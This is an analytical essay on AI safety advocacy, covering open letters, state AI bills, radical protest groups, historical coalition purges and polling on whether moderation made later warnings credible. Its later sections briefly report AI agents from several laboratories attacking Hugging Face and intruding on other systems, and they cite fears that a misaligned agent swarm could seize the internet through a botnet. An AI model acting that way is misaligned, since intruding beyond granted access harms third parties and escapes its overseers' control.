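In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Researchers would use the pause to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems, liability for harm and a proper auditing industry. Moderates ask for most of these measures too, but the letter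 combined them with a pause.

The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatures. Fortune (2023) reported that early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The Decoder counted three DeepMind researchers among the first signatories and nobody from OpenAI. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, and Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Yudkowsky did not sign either, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

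Two months later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. According to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the center wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about and to show how many experts took them seriously. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed. So did Bengio, Mostaque and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had all signed the pause letter, and Bill McKibben, whose divestment campaign had widened the American climate debate a decade earlier. Three more of Anthropic's founders, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, also signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

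The one-sentence statement made a more frightening claim than the pause letter, which never used the word "extinction" and phrased its worst fears as questions. The laboratory leaders signed the statement, which made no demands, after declining to sign the letter, which called for a pause. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the statement had even less nuance than the letter Altman had criticised, but had dropped "that contentious pause business".

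The third statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, again called for a ban. It would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The institute reports 71,390 signatures on the statement's own page and 134,015 in its list of open letters, without explaining the difference. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed, along with people who rarely agree, among them Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*).

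| | March 2023 | May 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Six-month pause on training beyond GPT-4 | None, beyond making the risk a priority | Ban on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support |
| Bengio, Russell, Mostaque | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told reporters he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers, whom he described as stuck in a race, but hadn't expected them to sign. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* reported that Musk, the best-known signatory of the pause letter, had been quietly founding his own AI company at the time. Employees were freer to sign, and the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban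 the Development of Superintelligence* mentions researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories.

*AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argues that the leaders' absence from the signatories is inconsistent. Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all said that they would slow down if they could, or that they wished they had more time, which is close to what the statement proposes. It also suggests that their certainty that coordination could never happen was convenient for them. Hassabis later said at Davos that he would probably support a pause if everyone joined, which makes his absence even more inconsistent. Amodei has a better excuse, because he thinks authoritarian states would not comply.

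Moderates don't seem to be refusing to be seen with radicals. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed alongside Bengio and Russell when the text didn't require them to stop anything. Three statements are a small sample, though, and more changed between them than the request. By 2025 the laboratories were worth far more, the American government had turned against regulation, and the preamble to the new statement named the companies' own goal as the problem, so signing it would have meant the laboratories' leaders condemning their own business plans. In July 2026 Amodei did sign a milder request, for the government to help build the tools that a slowdown would need, together with OpenAI's chief scientist and more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, as Fortune (2026) reported.

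The groups that organised the statements have not split over them. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the 2025 statement built on its own 2023 statement. According to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025), many people signed both of the Future of Life Institute's appeals, although laboratories had largely ignored the first.

People signed the 2025 text with different ideas of what it meant. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Soares would have written something else, but signed because he didn't want to quarrel over small differences. Kokotajlo considered it common sense and noted that it was not a detailed policy.

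The most careful objection came from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House. He argued that putting the policy into practice would need a global body with enormous power, and that a rule of "not until proven safe" would stop ordinary research as well. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had just said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. Kokotajlo was surprised, since he had assumed the "proven safe" condition was a concession to people like Ball. Ball's objection was about how the policy would work, so it would stand whatever estimate of catastrophe its supporters gave.

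### SB 1047

Supporting a bill is a harder test of an alliance than signing a statement, because a company that supports a bill has to comply with it if it becomes law. If distancing splits allies, we would expect moderates and people who want a halt to take opposite sides on the same bill, or one group to refuse to help the other.

The largest fight was over SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Anthropic took two positions on it. In July 2024 it told the legislature that it did not support the bill as written, though it called the core aims worthy. It mainly objected that the state could punish a company for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. It preferred to hold companies responsible after a disaster, with the quality of their safety plans counting for or against them. It also opposed a new state agency to write the detailed rules.

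Legislators then removed the new agency from the bill and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) said the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but was "not certain of this", and it never formally asked Newsom to sign.

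OpenAI opposed the bill and said the federal government should regulate AI instead. Google and Meta also objected, and Meta warned that the bill would make California a worse place to develop AI, as Nidumolu reported for Reuters. Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, told Newsom that OpenAI's opposition disappointed but didn't surprise them.

The groups that wanted a halt supported the bill. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for it, and PauseAI's American branch asked Californians to contact their representatives. The Center for AI Policy's *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* called the bill "remarkably light-touch", which was meant to reassure Newsom, though the group wanted much stricter federal rules. Musk also backed the bill, as did film actors, the National Organization for Women and several start-ups. More than 4,000 people rang the governor's office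 in September to ask him to sign.

People's estimates of the risk predicted very little about which side they took on the bill. Altman and Amodei had signed the same sentence about extinction 15 months earlier, but their companies disagreed about the bill. People with estimates as far apart as Kokotajlo's 70 to 80% and the low figures common among academics were on the same side. The companies argued about who should regulate, when the state could sue and how much compliance would cost. Newsom gave a different reason. He said the bill regulated models by their size and expense, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

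Soares thought the bill too weak, as his complaints about small requests show, but he had advised its drafters and did not try to defeat it. On the day of the veto, the bill's three sponsors, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that its supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for that political arm, warned in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats from AI might appear quickly.

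### SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois

Newsom answered his critics by appointing a group of academics to advise on AI policy. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based much of his next bill, SB 53, on these recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

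Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and asked him to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had already signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter and was about to publish a call for a ban, welcomed the law and hoped other states would copy it. The institute announced the modest law and its own radical statement in the same newsletter, and nobody demanded that it choose between them.

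New York's RAISE Act changed more during the lawmaking process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning roughly a hundred deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said at the time that the company had not taken a position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and might burden smaller firms. Assembly member Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, replied that it covered only the largest developers. More than 150 parents later asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it unchanged.

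Hochul instead signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature would amend it to look more like SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models but kept a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, along with a new state office to oversee developers. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result while asking for a federal law. Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC, had named Bores as its first target in November, and it continued its campaign against him after the two companies welcomed his law.

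| Bill | Anthropic | OpenAI | Groups that want a halt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Did not support the first version, then mildly favoured the amended one | Opposed | Campaigned for it | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Endorsed | Did not endorse, and asked for other rules to count instead | Future of Life Institute welcomed it | Law, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Criticised the breadth of the first version, then welcomed the signed one | Welcomed the signed one | No known campaign against it | Signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 |

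In 2026, Illinois legislators had their own bill, SB 315, while OpenAI was backing a separate proposal there to protect developers from liability for some catastrophes. Liability had also divided the companies over SB 1047. People who agree on the odds of a disaster can still disagree about who should pay for it.

The most damaging quarrel during the SB 53 negotiations was over a subpoena, which gives an ally more reason to stop cooperating than being called a "doomer" does. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena from OpenAI to Calvin, who by then worked for Encode, a youth-led group that sponsored the bill. OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53, among other things. Musk was suing OpenAI over its change from a non-profit, Encode had filed a brief on his side, and OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin said the company was trying to intimidate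 people who supported the bill. A senior OpenAI employee also criticised the subpoena publicly.

Cooperation over these bills went mostly in one direction. People who wanted a halt worked for limited laws, while Amodei and Altman didn't sign anything that asked for a ban. The cost-benefit rule explains why, since a high estimate of the risk justifies both modest and drastic measures, and a low estimate justifies only modest ones. Moderates can therefore count on the radical flank's help with modest laws almost regardless of how they talk about that flank, as long as radicals think that a small gain now won't prevent a larger one later. Soares doubts this, and if more of his allies came to agree with him, they could stop helping.

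These laws may also understate how much distancing splits allies, because they got far enough for people to take sides. If distancing stopped a joint campaign from starting, there would be no votes or letters to examine.

### Threats, attacks and the limits of tolerance

Moderates are most anxious about two parts of the radical flank, Stop AI, which blocks the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and PauseAI, which forbids its members to do anything illegal. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Both groups issued statements condemning violence, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.

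PauseAI had to distance itself again in April 2026, when the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house was found to have reportedly posted 34 messages in its public online chat over a couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally and said violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* contrasts this response with that of ordinary social media users, some of whom joked about the attack or offered to pay the suspect's bail.

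The radical flank also distances itself from others. PauseAI says it will publicly cut ties with anyone who advocates violence, and it avoids general hostility to AI so that people don't mistake it for an enemy of technology. It sees its protests as a way to show politicians how many voters care, and thinks groups that brief legislators need that display of support. It also says its members' support is useful for any serious safety policy, including ones well short of a pause. A moderate could accept nearly all of this, although PauseAI still wants to stop the most advanced AI development.

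The clearest AI example of an organisation dropping an ally over what he said is the Center for AI Safety's split with John Sherman, a former television producer. The center hired him as its director of public engagement in 2025. A little over two weeks later, according to Transformer, clips circulated of a podcast on which he had said that people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the laboratories to "burn them down". The center parted ways with him and said that such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the industry down.

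The center objected to Sherman's language, which sounded like an invitation to arson. It can hardly have objected to his fear of extinction, since it had organised the extinction statement. The split did little harm, as Sherman went on campaigning through his own organisations and the center lost an employee it had barely begun to use. If the center had kept him, opponents could have quoted the clip after the attack on Altman's house.

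Hostile language also comes from the radical side. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* raises the concern that describing the leaders of rival groups as enemies makes conflict more likely. Its example is a post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Some readers replied that someone risking everybody's life is an enemy, and that treating them otherwise leaves their victims defenceless. Another worried that calling researchers evil drives away the people who need persuading. The author explains how hostile language could cause conflict but doesn't measure whether it does. If harsh words do end cooperation, a study of how distancing affects alliances would have to count Yudkowsky's as well as the milder "quasi-religious".

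### Who else might join

The argument about allies has become less about MIRI and Anthropic. It is increasingly about whether people worried about extinction should campaign with people who have never thought about superintelligence, including parents, unions, artists and residents fighting data centres.

Anton Leicht, a policy researcher, thinks AI safety advocates shouldn't try to build a mass movement. He believes their main assets are the credibility of their experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both. He also fears that a movement for everybody's grievances would end up with laws on data centres and child safety but none on extinction. He thinks popular campaigning exposes reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI testing, gave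 Transformer a more specific worry, that the two sides can't agree on basic facts such as how much water data centres use.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, replies that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that whoever brings organised voters will shape the result. He thinks extinction alone won't get hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance and children will, and that these are symptoms of the same concentration of power. The size of recent protests supports his point about extinction. Stop the AI Race, a march to Anthropic's office in March 2026, attracted somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The marchers asked chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else did too. Hassabis had said two months earlier that he would support almost the same policy, but he and the marchers did not work together on it.

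Cathy Rogers, who helped write Social Change Lab's report on AI protest, told Transformer that the climate movement can hold many different groups together because they share one goal, to slow and reverse warming. AI campaigners have no such shared goal. She wondered whether regular meetings could produce one, but many people Transformer spoke to were sceptical. Insiders can also point to fewer gains from their restraint now that the Biden order has been revoked and the European Union has delayed parts of its AI Act.

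Leicht and McCoy would both call the danger serious, and neither sees much use in arguing about P(doom). Leicht avoids crowds because he wants to keep extinction on the agenda, roughly the opposite of what people fear moderates will do. A disclaimer could still affect this wider alliance, though probably more through its content than its tone. A union that hears a laboratory leader reject doomerism and then promise enormous benefits has little reason to think he is on its side about jobs.

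Allies can also share or withhold money. PauseAI says it has worked in more than 15 countries on less than $600,000 since 2023, and that its funds would last only until October 2026. It blames the shortage on a common view among AI safety people that a public movement does less good than research or policy work. That view is a judgement about strategy, and PauseAI was asking for donations at the time. Some potential supporters hesitated for other reasons, including how little PauseAI had said about its relationship with its separate American branch. Still, funders who prefer respectable groups would also leave PauseAI short of money, and they seldom publish their reasons for saying no.

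### SANE in 1960

In some older movements, moderates went beyond criticism and expelled people. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) started in 1957 to campaign against nuclear testing. By the summer of 1958 it had about 130 local chapters and 25,000 members. Its leaders, including the magazine editor Norman Cousins, presented it as a sober group of respectable citizens.

In May 1960 SANE was preparing a rally of about 20,000 people in Madison Square Garden. Senator Thomas Dodd, who was investigating communist influence for a Senate subcommittee, summoned the rally's chief organiser, Henry Abrams, who refused to say whether he was a communist. Cousins asked him the same question in private and dismissed him when he declined on principle to answer. After the rally, SANE's board announced that it would not welcome communists as members and made its New York chapters apply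 for new charters on those terms. By most accounts roughly half of them refused and left. The chemist Linus Pauling, the movement's most famous scientist, withdrew his support, as did several prominent pacifists. Much of the student wing broke away over the next two years.

Dodd praised Cousins but still summoned more of SANE's activists, so the purge protected the organisation less than the board had hoped. The moderates did keep their access to government. Cousins carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1962 and 1963, and Kennedy's officials worked with him on the public campaign for the treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Senate approved the treaty in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19. An organisation with known communists on its staff would have found it much harder to get such a role.

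But a group that refused to exclude anyone also did well. Women tired of SANE's caution and hierarchy helped start Women Strike for Peace in November 1961, and the group claimed that 50,000 people joined its first day of action. When a congressional committee investigated it for communist links the next year, its founder, Dagmar Wilson, cheerfully said she had no intention of screening members, and newspapers mocked the committee. The group campaigned for the same treaty, and its success suggests that expelling members wasn't the only way to survive such an attack, at least by 1962.

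### The CIO in 1949 and 1950

The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), an American federation of unions in mass-production industries, expelled far more people. Several of its unions had communists among their leaders. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 denied the help of the federal labour board to unions whose officers would not swear that they were not communists. In 1948 the left-wing unions backed Henry Wallace for president, while the CIO supported Harry Truman. In 1949 and 1950 the CIO expelled 11 unions with between 900,000 and a million members, perhaps a fifth of its total.

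The largest was the United Electrical Workers (UE), with around half a million members. It had already begun to break with the CIO by withholding its dues. The CIO immediately chartered a rival union for the same workers, and the two fought over factories for years. The UE had about 200,000 members by 1953 and fewer than 100,000 by the end of the decade. Many of the people it lost went to the rival, but others joined different unions or none, and General Electric and Westinghouse could bargain with a divided workforce. The two unions did not strike General Electric together until 1969.

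The CIO's leaders gained a secure position in the Democratic Party, freedom from the charge that communists ran their unions, and an easier path to merging with the American Federation of Labor in 1955. They entered that merger as the junior partner, with about five million members to the AFL's ten million. Other things had also weakened the CIO, including a failed attempt to organise the South. The expelled unions might have shrunk under government pressure even if the CIO had stood by them, though the West Coast dockworkers' union, also expelled, did well.

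### Why criticism costs less than expulsion

In both cases, moderates gained standing with a government but lost members and money and spent years quarrelling. Amodei's remarks about doomers carry no comparable losses, because AI safety has no national federation that charters chapters or collects dues, and so nothing for him to expel anyone from. The nearest equivalents are a funder ending a grant, a coalition refusing a member, or a group dismissing an employee, as happened to Sherman. Those are the acts to watch for if one expects history to repeat itself.

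SANE and the CIO also acted under threats that AI moderates don't face. A Senate subcommittee could summon their members, and a statute penalised unions whose officers wouldn't sign non-communist affidavits. Critics accused communists of secretly obeying a foreign government, and a disagreement over probabilities gives no comparable reason to exclude someone. Yudkowsky and Soares state their aims on the cover of their book, so a moderate can work with them on a reporting law without suspecting hidden ones.

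Criticism, unlike expulsion, also leaves room for later cooperation. Half of New York's SANE chapters could no longer campaign under its name, and the electrical workers had no vote at the next CIO convention. By contrast, two months after Amodei called the doomers' arguments gobbledygook, the Future of Life Institute could still welcome SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed weeks earlier.

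## Whether past moderation makes a later warning more believable

Some people defend distancing as a way to build credibility for later warnings. They argue that people will listen to a warning from someone who has always sounded calm about AI, but have learned to ignore those who have predicted disaster for twenty years. The events of 2026 are a rough test of this argument. Amodei began the year warning against doomerism and asking for disclosure laws, and by September he was telling his own industry to slow down.

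### Research on unexpected messengers

Psychologists have known for decades that people give extra weight to a speaker who argues against their own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed some participants a newspaper interview in which a habitual criminal argued for either stricter or more lenient courts. Others read the same opinions from a respected public official. The criminal failed to persuade people when he asked for leniency, which would have benefited him, but was about as persuasive as the official when he asked for stricter courts. Textbook writers still use the experiment to illustrate why people trust a speaker who has nothing to gain, for example in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human. Chapter 8*.

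Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tried to explain the effect with a 1978 experiment, which Wood (1978) describes in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a small town whose main company could either overhaul its waste disposal, at some risk to its finances, or change slowly and perhaps pollute a river permanently. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Depending on the version, he had previously worked with either industry or environmentalists, and his audience was either company workers or environmentalists and people who depended on tourism. He persuaded participants more when the speech went against his background or against what his audience wanted to hear.

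The researchers' explanation is that listeners look for a speaker's reason for taking a position. If an environmentalist defends a river, listeners put it down to his background, so they think he is sincere but assume he sees only one side. If a speaker tells a crowd what it wants to hear, they doubt that he means it. If neither his background nor his audience explains his position, they think the most likely reason is that the facts convinced him.

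Listeners may believe that a lifelong pessimist like Yudkowsky is sincere and still attribute his forecast to his outlook. A moderate who has publicly criticised doomers doesn't have this problem, and distancing is supposed to make a later warning more believable for that reason.

Wood's own experiment suggests that the advantage is modest. She gave 288 female students two interviews with an invented student, Jim H. In the first he was for or against unlimited free speech, and in the second he argued for or against restricting pornography on campus, whichever the reader opposed. Readers changed their minds more when his second position clashed with his first. (One sentence in Wood's results says the opposite, but her discussion is clear.) The overall effect narrowly missed statistical significance, and neither group differed reliably from a third group, who knew nothing about Jim's views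 on free speech.

A surprising warning may therefore avoid the penalty for being predictable without gaining any extra credibility. In experiments, reluctant witnesses, who give evidence against their own side, were likewise more persuasive than biased witnesses but no more persuasive than neutral ones. A warning from a laboratory leader with years of careful moderation might be only about as believable as one from an unknown academic with no such record.

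Wood also found that readers remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when he surprised them, apparently because they took the surprise as an easy reason to accept his conclusion without much thought. An earlier study by Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite on subjects that affected students directly, such as their job prospects. People who fear for their jobs may therefore listen closely to what an unexpected messenger says about AI, while people with no stake may just notice who is saying it.

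The argument for stored credibility can also be put as a sum. A warning should shift a listener's belief by

odds of danger after = odds before × P(speaker warns if there is danger) / P(speaker warns if there is none)

As an invented example, suppose a listener puts the chance of danger at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If a moderate would warn in 90% of dangerous worlds and only 5% of safe ones, the warning is 18 times as likely in a dangerous world, and hearing it raises the listener's estimate to 67%. A warning from someone who would give it in every dangerous world and 95% of safe ones raises the estimate to only 10.5%. The moderate's advantage mostly disappears if the listener suspects that the moderate is chasing publicity or favourable regulation and would have warned in 60% of safe worlds too. The warning is then only 1.5 times as likely in a dangerous world, and the estimate rises to 14%.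 A listener who never noticed the moderation also has no reason to use the 5% figure.

### Amodei between January and September

Amodei could draw only partly on a reputation for calm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had presented even his January essay as a warning of "real danger" to civilisation.

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough and called for "more serious and binding regulation". Under his proposal, modelled on aviation, anyone who trained an AI model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to let a qualified outside body test it for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed, with protections against political favouritism. Companies would also have to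 secure their models against theft and report incidents promptly. Anthropic published a similar legislative proposal and promised to spend substantial money supporting it.

He gave Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview as the main reason for the change. He wrote that it had shown that the most advanced models threaten banks, infrastructure and national security, and he thought biological risks might soon follow. He still did not back the strongest measures. Governments might need to go further if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but for now, he wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves".

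In the June essay, Amodei wrote that the measures he and other safety advocates had been asking for "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". Some of his earlier restraint was evidently a judgement about politics. This partly answers Greenblatt's complaint that readers couldn't tell how much more Amodei would ask for. But it also gives suspicious listeners a reason to treat his calmer statements as tactical, and therefore as a weaker baseline for judging a later, more alarmed one.

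Three months later, Amodei (2026) went further again in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He said he was convinced by the speed of AI progress, which had been "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and by the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He thought an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could have done catastrophic damage, and feared that in 6 to 12 months one might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

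His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own staff, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this could break competition law, so it would need government support.
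- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

His use of the word "doomerism" also changed. In January he applied it to other people's mistakes. In September he listed it among the charges that Anthropic puts up with for informing the public about risk, "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". He did not concede that the people he used to criticise had been right. He wrote that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He compared studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

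### Warnings from laboratory staff

Other people inside the laboratories had warned of the dangers before the September essay. Amodei had signed the July letter in which laboratory employees asked the government to help prepare for a slowdown, so his support for slowing down was already partly public by September.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction in the days before the essay. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, which makes him a better example of someone arguing against his own interest than any chief executive. Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, then gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Newspapers around the world reported what both men said. Neither needed a public record of criticising doomers to get that coverage, because their jobs at Anthropic were enough to make the message surprising.

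The argument that past moderation makes later warnings more credible tends to merge two kinds of surprise. People are surprised when someone who sells AI says it is dangerous, and when someone who used to play down a danger stops doing so. Amodei's warnings cause the first kind simply because he runs Anthropic. Only the second kind depends on his having kept his distance from the radical flank.

### Rivals, the president and the accord

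Amodei's rivals responded quickly. According to the Indian news agency ANI, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Hassabis had said in January that he would probably support a pause if everyone joined, so he had already offered more than the new plan required. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

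None of this is good evidence that Amodei's moderation had earned him trust. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023 and needed no persuading. Altman had warned about superhuman AI since 2015, and his own company's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

President Trump rejected the idea. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blaming "negative forces" for raising the subject. He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Amodei's record matters little to a listener who firmly believes AI is a race against China.

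On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary. Each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. El Balad's *استطلاع*, an Egyptian report, adds that companies will let independent parties evaluate their models and meet regularly to agree on good practice. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, and it sets no limit on the speed of development. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

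### How close the new proposals come to the flank's

The table compares Amodei's two sets of proposals with the pause letter of 2023 and the accord.

| | Pause letter, 2023 | Amodei, June 2026 | Amodei, September 2026 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to training | Six months, for systems beyond GPT-4 | No | No | No |
| Limits on speed | Through the halt | No | Yes, agreed between companies and later between countries | No |
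| Outside checks | Audits of shared safety rules | Compulsory testing before release | Evaluators based inside each company | An outside auditor for each company |
| If a company refuses | Government imposes a moratorium | Government can block or reverse a release | Governments should require the evaluators | Nothing |

Amodei has moved a long way towards the flank on speed. In January he called substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". By September he was proposing limits for companies, and later countries, to agree on, although he admits that some steps may be much harder than others. The evaluators also address Mowshowitz's objection that the January essay never discussed building the capacity to slow down later, since Amodei now calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

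Amodei has not moved towards a halt. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants the extra time for companies to study present models and make them safer, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods can't produce a safe superintelligence however long anyone studies them. Yudkowsky and Soares could support the first step of his plan, and probably the second, while expecting both to fail. The 2025 call to ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe is closer to Amodei's plan, because both make progress depend on safety work. But the ban would leave the decision to scientists and the public, while Amodei's plan leaves most of it to companies and their evaluators.

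The accord adopted the mildest part of this. Visiting auditors are a weaker check than on-site evaluators with system access, and the government gained no power to stop a release.

### What the public thought before and after

Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026, and one of them predates nearly all of these events. Four of the five give results by party:

| Poll | What people said | All | Democrats | Republicans |
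|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

Most of the worry existed before Amodei changed his mind. The largest rise that can be drawn from the table, from 59% to 71%, is more than sampling error would produce, but the pollsters worded their questions differently. Amodei's essay is also only one possible cause of any real rise, along with the Hugging Face attack, Coxon and everything else that happened between the polls.

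The split between the parties is more informative. If a reputation for moderation makes a warning persuasive, it should win over people who had dismissed earlier warnings, and in January slightly more Republicans than Democrats had done so. Yet between January and the AP-NORC poll, the Republican figure stayed at 54% while the Democratic one rose by 12 points. Even in the Economist poll, the Republican figure is only five points higher than Fox's. Concern seems to have grown mostly among people who were already more concerned. This comparison has the same problem with wording, and it could miss some persuasion that Trump cancelled out by urging his supporters in the opposite direction during September.

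People also seem to have accepted the warning without trusting the people who gave it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll in which most Americans believed AI leaders' claim that the technology could destroy humanity. In a late-September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% worried that future AI might threaten human survival, but 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to El Balad. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that companies were calling for a slowdown, and 73% thought the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. If Amodei's past moderation had made him a trusted messenger, the public would probably think somewhat better of people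 like him.

Politico's result also looks less reliable when compared with an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, in which 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. Politico's respondents may well have believed that AI could destroy humanity while thinking it unlikely.

On policy, polls show more support for Amodei's version than for the flank's. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* says in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and only 12% in its poll chose to stop. In a Quinnipiac poll, 30% chose stopping until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. The two surveys differ in other ways, but people apparently find a halt more acceptable when it comes with a reason and an end point.

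### Credibility, incidents or pressure

There are three main explanations for why warnings about AI got much further in September 2026 than before: Amodei had earned a hearing, the agents' attacks had made the danger visible, or the radical flank and the staff had pushed the leaders into speaking.

The evidence is strongest for the incidents. Amodei cites one of them as a reason for changing his mind, and Hendrix notes that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' systems. In the ABC News poll, people rated the hacking of secure computers as the most likely harm, and 73% called it a high risk, including majorities in both parties. The Engagious focus groups also support this, since they responded better to the Hugging Face story than to executives' warnings. But the participants heard nothing about Amodei's moderate record, so the groups can't show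 that it had no effect.

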